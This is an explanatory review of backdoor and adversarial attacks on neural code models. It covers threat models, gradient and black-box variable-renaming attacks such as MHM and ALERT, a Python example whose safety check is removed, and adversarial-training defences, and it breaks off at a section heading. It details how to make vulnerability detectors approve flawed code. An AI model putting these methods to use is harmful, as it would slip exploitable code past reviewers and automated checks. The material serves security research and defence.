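# Backdoor and adversarial attacks on neural code models, and the limits of their threat models

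## What is a code model, and what counts as an attack on one?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input, produces it, or does both. Programmers use code models to look for bugs, search large collections of software and, increasingly, write software. Like other neural networks, these models can be deliberately manipulated, and research has focused on two families of attack. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature. An adversarial attack leaves the trained model alone and alters its input, often very slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers developed both mostly on images before applying them to code. Code is an unusual target because a program does something when it runs, and a person can rewrite much of its text without changing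 what it does.

Take a short Python function that opens a file whose name comes from a user:

```python
def read_report(filename):
    # Only files inside REPORTS may be read.
    path = (REPORTS / filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise PermissionError(filename)
    return path.read_text()
```

`REPORTS` is the full path of a folder. The function joins the user's file name to it, works out where the resulting path leads, and rejects the path if it leads outside the folder. Without this check, a user could put `../`, which means "go up one folder", in the name and read files the program's owner never meant to share. Security engineers call this path traversal.

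Code models do different things with such a function. A classifier labels it, as when a vulnerability detector marks it "safe" or "vulnerable". A search model takes an English query, such as "read a file from a fixed folder", and ranks thousands of functions by how well they match. A summariser describes the function in a sentence. A completion model takes the first few lines and proposes the next ones, and a generator writes the whole function from a request. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 68 papers, sorts these tasks into understanding code (classification, search) and generating text or code (summaries, completions, whole functions). An attacker would want a detector to mark unsafe code "safe", a search model to rank a flawed function highly, and a completion model or generator to produce code with the check missing.

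Chen and colleagues begin their history of code models in 2012, with statistical models that predicted the next word of a program from the few words before it. Developers first trained later networks, such as CodeBERT, to predict hidden words in a large general collection of code, then trained them further on a smaller labelled set for one task. A team that wanted a detector and a search engine would train a separate copy for each. Much of the early attack research used these small, single-purpose models.

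Large language models replaced most of them, since one large model can do all of these jobs on request. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, reports that success rates on *HumanEval*, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, rose from single digits to over 95%. The newest form is the coding agent, a language model running in a loop that opens files, runs commands, edits a project and submits the result. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which sells such tools, reports that 90% used agents at work weekly in mid-2026 and 68% used them daily. On the code-hosting site GitHub, agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code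 required extra 4 million CPU cores*.

This matters for security because an agent takes in a lot of text, and many different people can write parts of it. A 2020-style detector received only one function, while an agent may also receive neighbouring files, a bug report, commit messages, and instructions from whoever runs it. Everything a model receives besides the code it has to judge or complete is its context.

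### Two channels

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes source code as two channels in one text: an algorithmic channel, which specifies what the computer executes, and a natural-language channel of names and comments, which explains the code to people. The computer discards comments and ignores what names mean, as long as the program uses the same name whenever it refers to the same thing. Human readers use both channels and rely on names to save effort. Someone who sees a function called `quicksort` will usually assume that it performs a quicksort, without working through the steps.

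The natural-language channel makes up much of a program's text. Identifiers, the names that programmers choose, account for almost 70% of the characters in source code, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017). A network trained on raw program text receives all of this text, and nothing in the training marks the part that the computer would ignore.

Changing only the names in a program can show how much a model relies on them. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) did this with several large models. On ordinary classes with descriptive names, the score of GPT-4o's summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 (GPT-4o also did the grading, which is a weakness). Given a Minesweeper game with its names stripped out, the model no longer identified the game and described grid updates line by line. On solutions to programming contests, where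 names tend to be one or two letters, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. More surprisingly, changing the names also made models worse at predicting a program's output, which names should not affect at all. First-try accuracy on the contest problems dropped from 85.4% to 71.2%. Le and colleagues suspect that familiar names help a model retrieve patterns it has memorised.

Those models are old, and the size of the effect varies with the task. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) replaced the names in code with random ones and asked models which algorithm the code implemented. Their recall, the share of true cases they found, fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points. However, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed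 scrambled code. Models seem to use both channels, and nobody should assume a fixed ratio between them.

Casalnuovo and colleagues suggested that an analysis tool could use names and comments to choose where to look first, and that a mismatch between the channels, such as a stale comment, could point to a bug. They limited the first idea to "a non-adversarial setting"; an attacker can also write names and comments, and so could misdirect the tool.

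### When two programs are the same

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) gives the usual definition of when two programs behave the same. Programs *p* and *q* are functionally equivalent if they produce the same observable result on every input, that is, if *p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) for all *x*. Two sorting methods can be equivalent in this sense even if one is far slower. An edit is function-preserving if the edited program is equivalent to the original, and a functional change otherwise.

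Here is the function with a variable renamed, `path` having become `item`:

```python
def read_report(filename):
    # Only files inside REPORTS may be read.
    item = (REPORTS / filename).resolve()
    if not item.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise PermissionError(filename)
    return item.read_text()
```

Here it is with only the comment changed:

```python
def read_report(filename):
    # Return the text of one report.
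    path = (REPORTS / filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise PermissionError(filename)
    return path.read_text()
```

And here it is without the safety check:

```python
def read_report(filename):
    # Only files inside REPORTS may be read.
    path = (REPORTS / filename).resolve()
    return path.read_text()
```

Only the last is a functional change, and it is easy to miss. All four versions return the same text for an ordinary file name and differ only when a name leads outside the folder, so the dangerous version would pass a set of tests that tried a hundred ordinary reports. Its comment is also now false and would mislead any person or model that relied on it.

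Testing can't prove that two programs are equivalent, because it samples inputs and the definition covers all of them. Equivalence is also undecidable, which means that no procedure can decide it for every pair of programs. Take any program *P* and build two others. The first runs *P*, throws away the result and returns 1. The second just returns 1. These two are equivalent exactly when *P* eventually finishes. So a procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could also decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

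Attackers avoid the general question by picking edits from a list that they know to be safe. *NatGen* (2022) points out that such a list is possible because code's algorithmic channel, the part that determines what the program does, is precise. In English, nearly every rewording shifts the meaning a little. Maveli and colleagues used four kinds of edit in their benchmark: renaming variables, inserting code that never affects the result, turning `a > b` into `b < a`, and rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop. Even these edits need care. Renaming a local variable such as `path` is harmless because the name exists only inside the function, but renaming a parameter such as `filename` could break a caller that passes the value by that name.

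The benchmark excludes comment edits because comments are documentation and don't affect what the code does. That is sensible if the aim is to test a model's grasp of program behaviour. But the same fact makes comments attractive to an attacker, who can edit them without checking that the program still behaves the same way. This also applies to other non-executed text around a program, such as commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to their changes) and descriptions of proposed changes.

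### Describing an attacker

How dangerous an attack is depends on what the attacker must already have. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the limits the attacker must respect. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) organises 79 papers by threat model.

The goal is the wrong result the attacker wants, which may be a specific answer, such as "safe", or any wrong answer.

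Attackers differ in how much they know about the model, with white-box and black-box access at the two extremes. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. The attacker can use these gradients to search directly for a damaging new variable name. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

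An attacker may have access to the training data, the model's weights (its parameters), the input, or the context. As an example of access to the weights, Yang and colleagues mention a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security put a tampered language model on Hugging Face, a site from which developers download models. An attacker with access to the context does not need to touch the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and varied only the surrounding text: who had supposedly written the code, how the request described the task, and what an earlier analysis had supposedly found. Every language model they tested was influenced to some degree. Often a model changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable without finding the actual flaw.

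Constraints keep an attack from being trivial. For code, the usual constraint is that edits must preserve function. An attacker who wants to get flawed code past a detector needs the flaw to survive the edit, and if the edit repaired the flaw, the detector would be right to label the code safe. Yang and colleagues add stealth, meaning that a person or a scanner should not notice the change. For attacks on training data, they also require the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls, to be low.

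The last item, the trigger, applies only to backdoors. It is the input feature that activates the hidden behaviour, such as a particular variable name or a word in a comment.

Suppose an attacker wants a vulnerability detector to approve the version of `read_report` that lacks the check. There are at least three ways to go about it:

| | Renaming variables | Planting a backdoor | Adding a misleading description |
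|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Safe" for this function | "Safe" for any function with the trigger | "Safe" for this function |
| Knowledge | White-box or black-box | Possibly nothing about the model itself | Black-box |
| Point of access | Input | Training data | Context |
| Constraint | Function-preserving edits only | Few altered examples; normal accuracy on other code | Must look like an ordinary description |
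| Trigger | None | A chosen feature, such as a name | None |

The backdoor differs from the other two in its timing. Training a network means choosing the parameters that make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Someone who adds or alters examples, which is called data poisoning, therefore changes the parameters, and every user of the finished model gets the changed parameters. Renaming and misleading descriptions happen when the model is used, after the parameters are fixed, so they affect only the answers to those inputs. A backdoor involves both stages, since someone plants it during training and it does nothing until the trigger appears in an input.

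### Counting successes

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. For example, suppose a detector correctly flags 160 of 200 vulnerable functions and misses 40. An attacker then renames variables in all 200, and the detector misses the same 40 plus 40 more. The success rate is 25% if only the 160 functions the detector originally flagged count as attempts, and 20% if all 200 do. It rises to 40% if all 80 missed functions count as successes, including the 40 the detector missed before the attack.

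The natural way to measure a backdoor's success rate is over inputs that contain the trigger, and this rate needs to be reported with how often the model gives the same wrong answer when the trigger is absent. Models that write code can produce many suggestions for one request, so their rate can be calculated per suggestion or per request. Suppose an assistant makes ten suggestions for each of 50 requests, and 60 of the 500 suggestions are insecure. The rate is then 12% per suggestion. If those 60 are spread over 30 of the requests, 60% of requests received at least one insecure suggestion.

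## How can renaming a variable change a model's answer?

Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, but it can change a neural network's answer because the network converts every name into numbers and computes its answer from them. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which new name is likely to produce the answer they want. Researchers developed these attacks between 2019 and 2022 on models that were small by today's standards, so their success rates are mostly of historical interest. Their definitions, including their rule about which edits an attacker may make, have lasted longer.

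### What counts as a small change

The attack comes from image recognition. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, *x*, and an attacker adds a list of small changes, *δ*, whose overall size, ‖*δ*‖, must not exceed a limit, *ε*. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026), a study of attacks on models that compare compiled programs, describes two standard ways of finding *δ*. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient to change the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent takes many such steps and brings *δ* back within the limit after each one.

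The limit keeps people from noticing the change and keeps the right answer the same, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel has changed slightly.

Code has no equivalent of a slightly shifted pixel. A program contains the name `path` or some other name, and a reader can see which. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) write in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* that "every change is perceptible in code". The number of changed characters also doesn't measure how much a program's behaviour changes. In `read_report`, deleting the word `not` removes three letters and reverses the safety check, so the function refuses files inside the folder and returns files outside it. Renaming `path` changes the text in three places but has no effect on behaviour.

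Researchers therefore replaced distance with functional equivalence as the main constraint. This keeps the correct answer the same, since a vulnerable function stays vulnerable if its behaviour doesn't change. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the requirement as stricter for programs than for images, because a change should both escape human attention and preserve behaviour. Equivalence guarantees only that behaviour is preserved, so a variable can still have an absurd name that is easy to spot. To limit this, the early studies capped the number of edits, and some later ones also required natural-looking names.

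An attack needs the correct answer to stay the same, and equivalence is a stand-in for that. An edit can change what a program does without changing the correct answer. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) attacked models that predict types, such as whether a value is a number or a piece of text, and allowed changing a 2 to a 7 because both are numbers. A rename that preserves the program's function can also make the stored answer wrong. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022) encountered this in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, which tested models that answer questions about code. Some of the questions and answers mentioned variables by name, so they had to rename the variables there too. Equivalence is a good fit for vulnerability detection, where the answer depends on what the code does.

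### Following the gradient to a new name

Let *c* be a program, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's parameters, and Δ(*c*) the set of programs the attacker can make from *c* by allowed edits. The loss *J*(*θ*, *c*, *y*) rises as the model gives *y* a lower probability. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, and so looks for the program *c*′ in Δ(*c*) that maximizes *J*(*θ*, *c*′, *y*). In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label, *y*_bad, and looks for the *c*′ in Δ(*c*) that minimizes *J*(*θ*, *c*′, *y*_bad).

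Trying every program in Δ(*c*) would take far too long, so Yefet and colleagues used the gradient to guide the search. They allowed two edits, renaming one local variable or declaring a new variable that the program never uses, because a tool can make either safely without analysing the program.

The first step is to write the name in a form that has a useful gradient. A model usually stores a table with one row of numbers per name and looks up a row by its position. Positions are whole numbers, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. Yefet and colleagues therefore represented the name as a one-hot vector, *v*, with one entry for every name the model knows. The entry for the current name is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying the table by *v* gives the same row as the lookup, but the entries of *v* can vary continuously, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each of them.

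Next, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to *v*. Training works out how the loss depends on the parameters and adjusts those. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input:

*v*′ = *v* − *η* ∇*J*(*θ*, *c*, *y*_bad)

Here *η* is the step size. For an untargeted attack, the minus becomes a plus and the correct label *y* replaces *y*_bad, because the aim is to move away from the right answer.

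The new vector is a mixture of names, but the program needs a single name, so the attacker takes the one with the largest entry. After checking that no other variable already uses that name, the attacker renames every occurrence of the variable and runs the model. If the answer hasn't changed as intended, the attacker repeats the process from the new name.

Suppose a detector gives the version of `read_report` without its safety check a 10% chance of being safe. The attacker wants the answer "safe" and may rename `path` to `item`, `result` or `buffer`. The numbers in this example are invented. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of "safe", so it starts at 2.30 and must fall below 0.69, the loss at 50%, for the detector to answer "safe".

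| Name | Gradient, round 1 | Estimated loss | Gradient, round 2 | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `path` | 0.2 | 2.30 (current) | 0.3 | 1.25 |
| `item` | −0.1 | 2.00 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| `result` | −0.9 | 1.20 | 0.1 | 1.05 (current) |
| `buffer` | 0.4 | 2.50 | 0.2 | 1.15 |

The attacker estimates the loss for a new name by adding the new name's gradient to the current loss and subtracting the current name's gradient. In round 1, `result` has the lowest estimated loss, at 2.30 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.20. The attacker makes the change and runs the model. The actual loss is 1.05, which corresponds to a 35% chance of "safe", an improvement but not enough to change the answer. In round 2, `item` has the lowest estimated loss, at 0.35. The actual loss is 0.48, or a 62% chance of "safe", so the detector now calls the function safe.

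The estimates are rough because the gradient describes only tiny changes, and swapping one name for another is a large change. In round 1, the estimated loss for `item` was 2.00, but the actual loss was 0.48. An attacker who had tried the two names with the best estimates in round 1 would have found `item` immediately, so Yefet and colleagues let the search try several names per round as well as run for several rounds. With only three candidates, it would be easier to try them all. The gradient becomes useful when the model knows 100,000 names, because one calculation scores all of them.

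### How well it worked

Yefet and colleagues attacked three models. Code2vec read a Java method with its name removed and predicted the name from about 200,000 possibilities. GGNN and GNN-FiLM read a C# program as a graph of connected parts and filled a blank with one of two to five variables. All the options would compile, so every wrong choice was a real bug. The success rates below count only programs that the model handled correctly before the attack.

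| Model | Edit | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2vec | Rename a variable | 94% | 17% to 90%, depending on the target |
| Code2vec | Add an unused variable | 78% | 2% to 77%, depending on the target |
| GGNN | Rename an unrelated variable | 42% | 31% |
| GNN-FiLM | Rename an unrelated variable | 16% | 12% |

In one example, code2vec predicted the name `sort` for a sorting method with 98.54% probability. After Yefet and colleagues renamed the parameter `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97% probability. In another example, they gave a local variable in one C# method a meaningless seven-letter name, and GGNN then filled a blank in a different method with the wrong field.

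The paper's abstract reports a success rate of "up to 89%" for targeted attacks. That figure is for the easiest of ten randomly chosen target names, and the average was about 39%. An attack without gradients did slightly better on the easiest target. It counted which variable names appeared most exclusively in training methods with the target name, and inserted one of those. It also beat the gradient attack on three of the other nine targets. Even choosing names at random changed 66% of code2vec's answers when allowed as many tries as the gradient attack. Code2vec seems to have learned many direct associations between variable names and method names, which simple attacks were often enough to break.

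The two graph models were more robust, and random changes to a name altered less than 5% of their answers. Yefet and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that code2vec had far more parameters and that the graph models had at most five options to choose from. An attack can find a wrong answer much more easily when there are 200,000 of them than when there are four. These differences make it hard to say how much a model's design matters.

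### Several edits at once

A single rename is a weak attack compared with a series of edits. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, defined the *k*-adversary, an attacker who can apply up to *k* edits in sequence. They used eight kinds of edit, including renaming variables, adding code that has no effect, and inserting print statements. With *k* = 5, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of five edit types, before counting the choices of where each edit goes and which names to use.

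Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the problem in two with program sketches. A sketch is a program in which the edits are in place but their details are still blank. Here is one for the unsafe `read_report`, with a rename and a print statement:

```python
def read_report(filename):
    print("[blank 1]")
    [blank 2] = (REPORTS / filename).resolve()
    return [blank 2].read_text()
```

The attacker picks a sketch, then uses the gradient to fill its blanks, much as Yefet and colleagues did for a single name. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the edits and their positions at random in their experiments, so they optimised only what filled the blanks.

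With the print statement added, `read_report` returns the same text as before, but it also prints something that a user could see and another program could read. If printed output counts as part of a program's observable result, the two versions are not equivalent, although the difference is usually harmless.

Srikant and colleagues took up the part that Ramakrishnan and colleagues had left to chance. They call any place where an edit could go a site, such as a variable or a gap between two lines. For a program *P*, a vector *z* records which sites to change (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *u* records which word to put at each. The edited program is then

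*P*′ = (1 − *z*) · *P* + *z* · *u*, with at most *k* sites changed.

The original word stays where *z* is 0, and the new word replaces it where *z* is 1. All occurrences of a variable change together.

Gradient-based search requires continuous values, so Srikant and colleagues let the entries of *z* and *u* take any value between 0 and 1, which meant a site could be 70% selected. They moved both vectors along the gradient, pulled them back within the constraints after each step, and then used the fractions as probabilities to sample an actual program. They tried updating *z* and *u* together (joint optimisation) and in turn (alternating optimisation). The loss varied sharply between nearby points, which can trap a search in a poor solution, so they smoothed it by averaging over ten points with small random shifts.

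They tested these methods on a model that predicts a function's name from its code, using 2,800 Python functions that it had named correctly. To calculate the success rate, they counted each word of a name separately. If the right name is `read_report` and the model predicts `read_file`, one of the two words is wrong, so the attack scores 50% on that function.

| Attack | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
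| Random sites and random words | 0% | 0% |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues: random sites, optimised words | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Joint optimisation | 23.3% | 42.0% |
| Alternating optimisation | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| Alternating optimisation with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% |

The advertised 52% improvement is a relative increase, from 19.9% to 30.3%. Smoothing, which improves the search, accounts for about 7 of those 10 points, and choosing the site for only about 3. Adding more sites brought diminishing returns, with the best attack reaching about 60% at 20 sites instead of 5.

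Random edits achieved nothing here, while random names had fooled code2vec two times out of three. The two results come from different models and different ways of counting, and Yefet and colleagues gave their random method several tries on each program. A claim that a model "resists random renaming" means little without those details.

### Training on the attacks

The obvious defence is to show the model altered programs during training and teach it the right answers. Adversarial training does this with the most damaging alterations available. Ordinary training looks for parameters *θ* that make the average of *J*(*θ*, *c*, *y*) small. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

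minimise over *θ* the average of [ the maximum over *c*′ in Δ(*c*) of *J*(*θ*, *c*′, *y*) ]

The inner maximum is the untargeted attack described above. The trainer runs the attack on each example, updates the parameters to reduce the loss, and then has to attack again, because the old adversarial examples may no longer work on the new parameters. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for code, so the trainer uses a quick, approximate attack. In Yefet and colleagues' experiments, even a single attack step per example made training about three times slower.

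They compared this defence with several others on code2vec. The F1 score in the table measures how well the model names methods when nobody is attacking it. The original model scores 100 because the test contains only methods it had named correctly.

| Defence | F1 without an attack | Untargeted renaming attacks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6% |
| Hide all variable names from the trained model | 80.0 | 100% |
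| Train a new model without variable names | 90.4 | 100% |
| Hide the name that fits in least | 97.9 | 74% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 69% |
| Brief adversarial training at the end | 85.1 | 14% |

A model that never receives variable names can't be fooled by renaming them, but it loses about a tenth of its score. Another defence lowers the score by only about 2%. It compares the numbers that represent each variable with the average for the other names and values in the program, and hides the most distant variable if the gap is large enough. Its results depend on Yefet and colleagues' stated assumption that the attacker can access the model but not the defence. An attacker who knew about the filter could search only among names that would pass it.

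Adversarial training also worked fairly well for Srikant and colleagues. Their strongest one-site attack succeeded 30.3% of the time against the ordinary model. Training on Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack lowered this to 19.1%, and training on Srikant and colleagues' own attack lowered it to 13.8%. The 2022 version of *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* reports that in every comparison, adversarial training beat data augmentation, which simply adds edited programs to the training set.

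Bielik and Vechev got a much less encouraging result when they trained five kinds of network to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript. The ordinary models were right 83% to 89% of the time, but only about half of their predictions withstood attack. Adversarial training raised that share by 7 percentage points for one network, by 6 for another, and by just 0.2 for the weakest. They attribute this to the models using the whole program for every prediction. A type may depend on one line, but changing a name hundreds of lines away can affect the answer, and there are too many possible edits to cover in training.

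Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests, because a defence that stops a short search may not stop a long one. Bielik and Vechev ran up to 1,300 rounds of attack on each prediction and counted it as robust only if every round failed. Srikant and colleagues ran a few rounds and changed one site.

Bielik and Vechev's own solution had three steps. They first let the model decline to answer when its confidence was low. They then removed as many connections as possible from the graph that represented the program, without making the predictions noticeably worse. To predict that `parseInt` returns a number, for example, a model needs little more than the function's name, so after this pruning an edit elsewhere in the program cannot affect the prediction. Finally, they applied adversarial training. Models that could decline to answer were almost perfectly accurate and robust, but they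 answered only about 30% of the time. When the best model had to answer every time, still only 67.0% of its predictions withstood attack, up from 52.1% for the same network after ordinary training. Accuracy rose slightly, from 86.7% to 87.7%. Bui and Yu (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, likewise trained models to recognise unfamiliar programs instead of forcing an answer.

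Li and colleagues found the same weakness in GraphCodeBERT, a larger model pretrained on a large general collection of code. They trained it to detect defects in C functions, then attacked it with ALERT, a renaming method that favours natural-looking names. The attack fooled the ordinary model on 77.0% of the functions it had classified correctly. Data augmentation lowered this to 75.9% and plain adversarial training to 73.5%.

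Their plain version shifted the numbers that represent each word, within a size limit like the one for images, instead of making real edits. This is much faster than searching for actual names. But it shifted everything, including keywords such as `if` and `return`, and it could shift two occurrences of the same variable in different directions. No function-preserving edit does either, so the model was trained against attacks that could not occur. Li and colleagues then restricted the shifts to names and made them identical wherever a name appeared. The success rate fell to 65.9%, and accuracy on unaltered code rose from 64.1% to 66.1%, which is still low for a yes-or-no question.

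This rise in accuracy matters because earlier work, mostly on images, had suggested that making a model more robust necessarily makes it less accurate. Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) also improved both robustness and accuracy in *CLAWSAT*. Before training their model for a specific task, they taught it to represent a program and its adversarially altered version in nearly the same way. Compared with an earlier method that used random alterations, robustness improved by roughly 9% on summarising code, 3% on completing it and 1% on recognising duplicates, while accuracy improved by 6%, 2% and 1%.

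It is less clear how strong the attacks used in training need to be. Srikant and colleagues got better protection from a stronger attack, but *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which training on weak attacks that took little computation was enough to protect against stronger ones. The variety of the attacks may also matter. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) introduced an attack that inserts code written partly by a language model. Retraining offered little protection against it in vulnerability detection and in identifying a program's author, possibly because the inserted code varied so much.

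*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes adversarial training as still the main defence against function-preserving edits, and calls for tools that can generate many different edits and prove each one correct. But attackers now have only black-box access to many leading models, which companies offer only as online services. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that white-box attacks cannot run directly on such models. An attacker could still calculate gradients on a small public model and try the resulting program on a closed one. In 2019, Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that adversarial examples carried over from one model to another, but *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) reports that in code search, programs altered to fool small models also fooled larger and closed ones.

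## Do these attacks work on models whose internals are hidden?

These attacks do work on models whose internals are hidden, although much of the evidence comes from older models. An attacker without access to gradients can rename a variable, submit the program and check whether the model has become less sure of the right answer. Repeating this enough times fooled many small code models, and some of the altered programs fooled other models too. It is less clear how well recent large models resist such attacks, because the main tests of them used random edits, which do less damage than carefully chosen ones.

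### Searching without gradients

Black-box search starts from a program that the model classifies correctly. The attacker makes an edit that preserves the program's function, such as renaming a variable, and submits the result to the model. If the model's confidence in the right answer falls, the attacker keeps the edit and builds on it. The search ends when the model's answer changes or the attacker runs out of queries. The attacker uses confidence to choose edits, as a white-box attacker uses the gradient, but this is less efficient because each candidate name needs a separate query.

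A search that keeps only improvements can get stuck, for example when two renames would fool the model together but neither lowers its confidence alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, dealt with this by borrowing Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a statistical method that explores a large set of possibilities and spends most of its time on the promising ones. Their attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), picks one of the program's names at random, picks a random replacement that the program doesn't already use, and queries the model. If the confidence in the right answer was *p* before the rename and is *p*′ after it, MHM keeps the rename with probability

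min(1, (1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a detector assigns a probability *p* of 0.90 that the unsafe `read_report` is vulnerable, so 1 − *p* is 0.10. If a rename lowers *p* to 0.80, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, and MHM always keeps the rename. If a rename raises *p* to 0.95, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, and MHM keeps the rename half the time, which helps prevent the search from getting stuck.

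Zhang, Li and colleagues used MHM to attack two classifiers that identify which of 104 programming exercises a C or C++ program solves. Of the programs each classifier had labelled correctly, MHM succeeded on 71.3% with an LSTM, a network that reads a program as a sequence of words, and on 92.1% with ASTNN, a network that reads its grammatical structure. ASTNN was more vulnerable even though it was more accurate on ordinary programs (98.2% against 92.9%). An older attack designed for English text changed the LSTM's answer 92.5% of the time, but only 11.1% of the resulting programs were still valid code, so its real success rate was 10.3%.

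The way Zhang, Li and colleagues prepared the code probably helped MHM. They had removed all comments and replaced every number and string with a placeholder. Names were almost the only natural language left, so the models may have relied on them more than usual.

### Names that look natural

MHM treats all names as equally good, so it can produce very strange code. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-line C function that checks whether a buffer is empty. MHM fooled the model by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while the paper's own attack, ALERT, fooled it by renaming `buffer` to `queue`. Both versions run identically, but a reviewer would be much more likely to question the first. The paper cites an earlier study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects, where reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names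 or broken coding conventions.

ALERT gets its replacement variable names from CodeBERT, a model trained to predict hidden words in code. It hides a variable's name, collects 60 suggestions from CodeBERT, and keeps the 30 that CodeBERT represents most similarly to the original. It then estimates how much each variable matters by replacing its name with an "unknown" marker and adding up the drops in the attacked model's confidence over every place the name appears.

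ALERT starts with the variable that matters most to the model's prediction. It tries every candidate name for that variable, keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and moves on to the next variable. If the prediction still hasn't changed after the last variable, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a pool of different combinations of renames, mixes pairs of them, occasionally swaps in a random candidate name, and discards the combinations that lower the confidence least.

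Yang, Shi and colleagues tested ALERT on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, each fine-tuned for three tasks. The table gives the share of programs for which the attack changed the model's answer, counting only programs that the model had classified correctly and that had at least one local variable. To make the comparison fair, they restricted MHM to the natural-looking names that ALERT uses.

| Task | Model | MHM with natural names | ALERT, first search only | ALERT, both searches |
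|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting vulnerabilities | CodeBERT | 35.7% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | GraphCodeBERT | 55.2% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Recognising duplicates | CodeBERT | 20.1% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
| Recognising duplicates | GraphCodeBERT | 3.4% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Identifying the author | CodeBERT | 19.3% | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Identifying the author | GraphCodeBERT | 32.1% | 46.8% | 61.5% |

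The task made at least as much difference as the choice of attack. GraphCodeBERT was right about 97% of the time when detecting duplicates, and ALERT rarely fooled it. When detecting vulnerabilities, it was right only about 64% of the time, which is not much better than guessing, so its predictions were probably easy to flip.

Four experienced programmers compared 100 short C functions with their altered versions and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. ALERT averaged 3.95. The paper gives two different averages for MHM when free to use any name, 2.18 and 1.86. Either way, the difference is large enough to be convincing even with four raters. But the raters saw the changed names highlighted and were asked only about the names, so the study doesn't show how often a reviewer would notice an attack during ordinary work.

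*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) compared several attacks, including MHM and ALERT, and found that the more successful ones generally produced less natural code. This may be because bizarre identifier names make a program unlike anything in the model's training data.

Attackers can also search over edits other than renames. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* inserts code that never runs. It collects a model's answers on many programs, looks for grammatical patterns that tend to accompany one answer and not another, and inserts code with those patterns where it should lower the model's confidence most. It fooled GraphCodeBERT on 84.1% of programs when the task was to identify the author, compared with 61.5% for ALERT. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2022) extended black-box attacks to models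 that translate, repair or summarise code. These models have no single label to flip, so Jha and Reddy measured the drop in output quality, which was larger than under attacks designed for English text.

MHM and ALERT need to know how confident the model is, but many commercial services return only text. An attacker could estimate confidence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this multiplies the number of queries, which services often limit. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review, describes an extension of MHM that uses gradients to choose names, but this requires white-box access. ALERT also takes its candidate names from the same public model that its targets were built on, an advantage that an attacker might lack.

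### Borrowing an attack from another model

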